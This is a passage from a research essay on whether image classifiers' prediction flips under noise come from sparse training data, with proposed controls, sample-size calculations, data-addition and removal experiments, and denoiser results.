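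Another problem is that an image's sharpness can affect its likelihood. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) measured likelihood and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial damage such as blur, fog and noise. Blur, fog and JPEG compression lowered the accuracy but raised the likelihood. The suggested reason is that natural images have most of their contrast in large shapes and little in fine detail, so removing fine detail raises the likelihood of almost any picture.

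If some test pictures are blurrier than others, the blur could make them both harder to classify and higher in density. Researchers can check how much this matters by blurring every picture slightly and measuring its density and flip rate again. Blurring doesn't change how many similar scenes the training set contains, though it may change how closely the picture matches them.

The researchers should measure density within a class using the features of an encoder that wasn't trained on the classifier's labels. Distance to the nearest training pictures, also measured in feature space, is useful too. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* rejects straight-line distance between pixels for this purpose because it doesn't reflect how closely two pictures are related. Each of the five networks has its own training set, so the researchers should compute the distance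 separately for each set. The same test picture may have a close relative in one set and none in another, which lets the researchers compare different distances while keeping the picture the same.

### Controls, and the problem with margin

Low density tends to come with other properties that could cause flips. According to Xiong and colleagues, most of the 77 papers in their survey analyse one property of the data at a time, although the properties are hard to change independently. A study of fragile images should at least include JPEG file size, the contrast between object and background, human disagreement about the label, and margin. A simple model for picture $i$ is

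$$\text{flip}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{density}_i + \beta_2\,\text{file size}_i + \beta_3\,\text{contrast}_i + \beta_4\,\text{disagreement}_i + \beta_5\,\text{margin}_i + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. Ranks are safer than raw values here, because most flip rates are close to zero. The hypothesis predicts that $\beta_1$ is negative, so that denser pictures flip less.

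Controlling for margin may remove the effect the researchers are looking for. If sparse data put the boundary too close to a new photograph, the shortage of data causes fragility by reducing the margin, so comparing only photographs with equal margins would hide this effect.

In the toy model, the prediction for a picture with 25 nearby examples flips on average about 40 times as often as the prediction for one with 10,000. But if a particular network's boundary is 0.2 from both pictures, both predictions flip 2.3 per cent of the time at a sigma of 0.1.

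Leaving margin out of the analysis can also mislead. Pictures between two well-separated classes have low feature density and a small margin even with unlimited data, so they would seem to support the hypothesis even if the boundary view were right. A study should therefore report results both with and without margin as a control. If density no longer predicts flips after controlling for margin, either view could be correct. If it still does, density must affect flips other than through distance to the boundary, for example because the boundary curves more sharply around low-density pictures.

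Several networks make a better control possible. Count a margin as negative when the network mislabels the picture. In the toy model, network $j$ then has a margin of $m + b_j$, where $m$ is the distance to the ideal boundary and $b_j$ is the accidental error. Across networks with separate training sets,

$$\text{mean}(m+b_j) \approx m, \qquad \text{variance}(m+b_j) \approx \frac{1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of nearby training examples. The mean shows how close the picture is to the ideal boundary, and the variance shows how badly the data determine where the learned boundary goes. The researchers can control for the mean without removing the effect of sparse data.

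With only five networks, this is a rough estimate. For a picture with 25 nearby examples, the mean would have a standard error of 0.09, compared with a true margin of 0.3. Any error that all the networks share would also go undetected, because it would look like part of the true margin.

### How many pictures the test needs

Suppose that 10 per cent of the pictures in the lowest-density tenth are fragile, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. With 10,000 pictures, that is 100 out of 1,000 against 450 out of 9,000. The standard error of the difference is

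$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1000} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{9000}} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about one percentage point. The difference of five points is therefore about 5.1 standard errors, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.1 to 6.9 points. Chance alone would almost never produce it.

With 1,000 pictures, the same difference would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is too weak to rely on. If 6 per cent of the lowest-density tenth were fragile instead of 10 per cent, the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors even with all 10,000 pictures. Reaching three standard errors would then take about 56,000 pictures, slightly more than the whole ImageNet validation set.

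These figures are for a comparison without controls. Controls that correlate strongly with density leave less independent variation in density, so a study that includes all of them could need far more pictures. A null result on CIFAR-10 would rule out a doubling of the fragile share but not a modest increase.

### Adding training pictures

Even a strong correlation would support only the claim about where fragile images lie. To find out whether a shortage of data causes the fragility, researchers have to change the training data.

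Researchers could start by choosing 200 pictures with fragile predictions as targets and collecting new training pictures that resemble them in the respects that matter for their class. An encoder can propose candidates, but people should check both the resemblance and the labels. Researchers would then train one group of networks on the original data plus these pictures, and another on the original data plus the same number of pictures from the same classes that don't resemble the targets. Neither group would train on the targets.

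The toy model predicts very different effects for the two causes. Adding 75 relatives would lower the mean flip rate from 5.6 to 1.7 per cent for a target with a true margin of 0.3 and 25 nearby examples, but would leave it at 5.6 per cent for a target with a true margin of 0.16 and 10,000 nearby examples. If all the targets were of the sparse kind, the drop of 3.9 percentage points would be about 4.6 standard errors with 200 targets and a single network in each group. This assumes the boundary errors around different targets are independent, so a real experiment should train several networks per group.

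The second group of networks is essential because fragile pictures tend to become steadier after any retraining. Suppose researchers select test pictures that each have 25 nearby examples and a flip rate above 10 per cent for one network. In the toy model, these pictures have an average flip rate of about 27 per cent for that network. Retraining on a fresh sample of the same size would lower the average to 5.6 per cent without any extra data. Researchers who compared only the rates before and after adding pictures would credit the added pictures with the whole improvement.

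Finding enough pictures to add is hard. Researchers could train on half of CIFAR-10 and draw the added pictures from the other half, but a kind of picture that is rare in one half is also rare in the other. If the first half contains 25 relatives of a target, the second probably contains about 25 more. Adding them would lower the toy model's flip rate only to about 3.6 per cent.

Generated images might supply the examples that low-density regions lack. In 2022, Sehwag and co-authors used diffusion models to generate images from such regions. To test the hypothesis, researchers would still have to train classifiers on these images and compare flip rates on real ones. The generator itself would have had few examples of these kinds of images, so its mistakes may be concentrated where the experiment most needs valid ones.

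The comparison should cover the whole test set, because predictions can improve on the targets while getting worse elsewhere. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more resistant to small perturbations but significantly worse on images with fog or altered contrast.

### Removing training pictures

The reverse experiment starts with pictures whose predictions are stable, removes the most similar pictures from the training set and retrains the model. A control group loses the same number of unrelated pictures. This requires no new photographs, and the remaining labels are as reliable as before. Experiments on memorisation have already left pictures out of training, but they measured accuracy on clean pictures rather than whether predictions flipped.

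Small removals may have no visible effect even if the hypothesis is true, because flips in the toy model hardly increase until only about 100 nearby examples are left. The researchers should therefore remove related examples in stages and look for the point where flips start to increase.

Artificial pictures would allow a cleaner version of both experiments. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses an artificial version of MNIST in which a model turns a short code $z$ into a digit. Because the distribution of the codes is known, so is the density of a digit $x$, up to sampling error:

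$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x \mid z_t),$$

where the $z_t$ are randomly drawn codes. Most random codes produce digits that look nothing like $x$, so in practice the calculation draws more codes that could have produced it and corrects for the extra draws. The density of the codes and the density of the pictures turned out to be strongly correlated.

The same work followed digits along the path of an attack and found that accuracy fell as the density did. It measured only 15 generated digits this way, and the low densities belonged to altered pictures. But the dataset would suit a test with random noise. Researchers could leave the test digits and their densities unchanged, and choose how many training digits to draw from each region of the code space. Coverage would be the cause if flip rates followed the number of training digits, but not if they followed the density of the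 test digits whatever the training set contained.

### What each view predicts

The table lists the two versions of the under-training view separately because they differ on density. "Fragile" means fragile for a single network, and the networks have separate training sets.

| Measurement | Sparse tail | Sparse coverage almost everywhere | Boundary view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel density of fragile pictures | no clear prediction, because simplicity dominates | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |
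| Feature density within a class | lower than for steady pictures | about the same | lower if the classes are well separated |
| Feature density at equal mean margin | still lower | about the same | about the same |
| Distance to the nearest training pictures | larger | about the same | larger only for pictures between classes |
| Variance of the margin across networks | high for fragile pictures, low for most others | high for most pictures | low |
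| Human disagreement about the label | no higher than for steady pictures | no higher | higher |
| Adding relatives of fragile pictures | flips fall sharply | flips fall sharply | flips barely change |
| Adding the same number of unrelated pictures | flips barely change | flips may fall slightly | flips barely change |
| Removing relatives of steady pictures | flips rise after large removals | flips rise after small removals | flips barely change |

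Human disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a picture people agree about can still be ambiguous to a network trained on too little data.

A mixed outcome is quite likely. For example, adding relatives of the fragile pictures to the training data could remove only half of the flips around them. The size of the drop would then measure how much of the fragility comes from a shortage of data.

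### Are training pictures steadier than test pictures?

If predictions flip because the training set lacks similar examples, they should be steadier around training pictures than around test pictures, since the closest possible match for a training picture, the picture itself, is in the training set.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives the gap in stability between training and test pictures for the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The gap must include pictures the network mislabels, although at face value it counts only those labelled correctly, because otherwise the stability of training pictures at the weakest noise would be above 100 per cent. If the network labels practically all its training pictures correctly without noise, one can calculate the flip rates of these pictures from the published figures.

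| Largest change per pixel value | Flip rate on test pictures | Flip rate on training pictures (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.08 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 0.10 | 38.4% | 38.6% |
| 0.12 | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Under the weakest noise, training on a picture seems to halve its flip rate. This fits the under-training view, though half of the flips remain. Under stronger noise, training on the picture makes no difference.

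A shortage of similar photographs therefore can't be the main reason for the flips under stronger noise. The network has trained only on clean pictures, and this much noise apparently disturbs it whether or not the picture was in its training set. However, many varied pictures similar to the original might teach the network more about the surrounding region than a single copy does. A causal test should use weak noise, because the training pictures seem to make a difference there.

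### Fewer flips without new photographs

Training on noisy copies lowers flip rates without adding any photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this under Gaussian noise at their nominal setting of 0.08, which flips 38 per cent of the standard ResNet-18's correct predictions. The flip rate was 7.8 per cent for a network of the same design trained on Gaussian noise, and 3.3 per cent for an adversarially trained one. Training on noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures only to 93.3 per cent, a much smaller loss than with adversarial training.

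Training on noise removed about four fifths of the flips. The networks used the same 50,000 photographs, so this reduction did not require photographs of new kinds of scene. Such a large reduction also counts against the idea that noise of this strength hides the object, or that the pictures are too ambiguous to classify steadily.

Noise training adds noisy copies around all the pictures, common and rare alike, so its gain comes from more varied data in general rather than from filling sparse regions. This holds even if, as a supporter of the hypothesis could argue, every noisy copy is a new training example in pixel space. It would be useful to repeat the causal test with noise-trained networks. If the remaining flips become less frequent mostly when relatives of the targets are added to the training set, sparse coverage would explain those flips better than it explains the ones that noise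 training removes.

### Sampling low-density noise for image denoisers

The intervention that sounds most like the proposed test comes from image denoising, in which a network removes noise from a picture instead of labelling it. In *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024) took more training samples from low-density regions of the noise distribution, rather than of the distribution of pictures.

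If noise $s$ has $n$ values and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its log density is

$$\log p(s) = -\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so less probable noise is simply longer. In many dimensions, nearly all the noise has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and a denoiser rarely trains on anything much shorter or longer. Ning and colleagues' procedure draws several noise samples and keeps the least probable one, which is the longest. For a patch of 40 × 40 pixels, the longest of 100 samples is typically about 4 per cent longer than average.

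The experiment used DnCNN, a standard denoiser, trained on 400 greyscale pictures with noise of sigma 0.098. The new procedure supplied a third of the noise samples in one version and half in another. Another version mixed in ordinary noise with a slightly larger sigma, without selecting for density. The table gives the average quality of 12 denoised test pictures in decibels, where higher is better, under ordinary noise and under an attack that limits the change to each pixel. The last column converts the loss under attack into extra squared error.

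| Noise used in training | Ordinary noise | Under attack | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma 0.098 only | 30.39 | 29.51 | 22% |
| Mixed with sigma 0.100 | 30.40 | 29.82 | 14% |
| Mixed with sigma 0.102 | 30.38 | 30.02 | 9% |
| One third low-density samples | 30.39 | 30.02 | 9% |
| One half low-density samples | 30.35 | 30.19 | 4% |

The low-density samples clearly helped, and they hardly affected performance on ordinary noise. The number of pictures stayed at 400, so the improvement didn't come from having more data. But mixing in noise that was 4 per cent stronger worked just as well as using one third low-density samples, although it took about 200 passes through the training data instead of 100. The improvement therefore seems to have come from practice with slightly stronger noise.

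This makes sense given how the attacks work. Ning and colleagues found that the most damaging perturbations point in nearly the same direction as the noise already in the picture, so they make that noise longer. An attack that moves each pixel by up to three brightness steps could raise the effective sigma from 0.098 to about 0.108. A denoiser that has practised only at 0.098 removes too little of it. (The attacked pictures also seem to come from a fixed set made against DnCNN, so new attacks on each retrained network might do more damage.)

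The results suggest that how well the training data covers particular kinds of picture matters little for denoisers. The vulnerable directions looked alike around pictures with very different contents. Attacks also transferred between two DnCNN networks, one trained only on animals and the other only on landscapes. If a shortage of similar training pictures caused the weakness, the two networks should have been weak on different pictures. But a classifier has to recognise what a picture shows, so its weaknesses could depend much more on content.

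### More data in general

*In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) tested how errors depend on training set size. It searched for errors within the distribution the training data came from, so the altered inputs were still legitimate examples. Such errors were widespread, and networks started to become robust to the search only when the training set was extremely large.

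At that size, the result didn't depend on a lucky dataset or training run. The search's average success rate was 0.14 over repeated searches, 0.22 over networks trained from scratch, and 0.08 over networks trained on newly sampled data.

The proposed explanation combines parts of both views. The true boundary between the classes is complicated in many dimensions, and a finite sample contains almost no examples right next to it. The network therefore puts its boundary slightly in the wrong place and mislabels inputs near the true one. More data fixes this, as the under-training view predicts, but on this account the errors come from being near the boundary rather than from being a rare kind of example. The work adds data everywhere, so it can't show whether fewer, well-chosen examples would have done the same.

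The same problem affects training on generated pictures, which Xiong and colleagues list alongside collecting more real ones as a way to make networks more robust. A generator that imitates the training set mostly produces the kinds of picture that are already common, so if a network improves after training on a million of them, the gain is evidence that more data helps in general. To show that adding pictures from sparse regions helps in particular, researchers would have to train on an equal number of pictures generated for those regions and find that flip rates fall further. They would also need to check that the gain occurs on real pictures from those regions, since more varied training pictures could make a network steadier everywhere.
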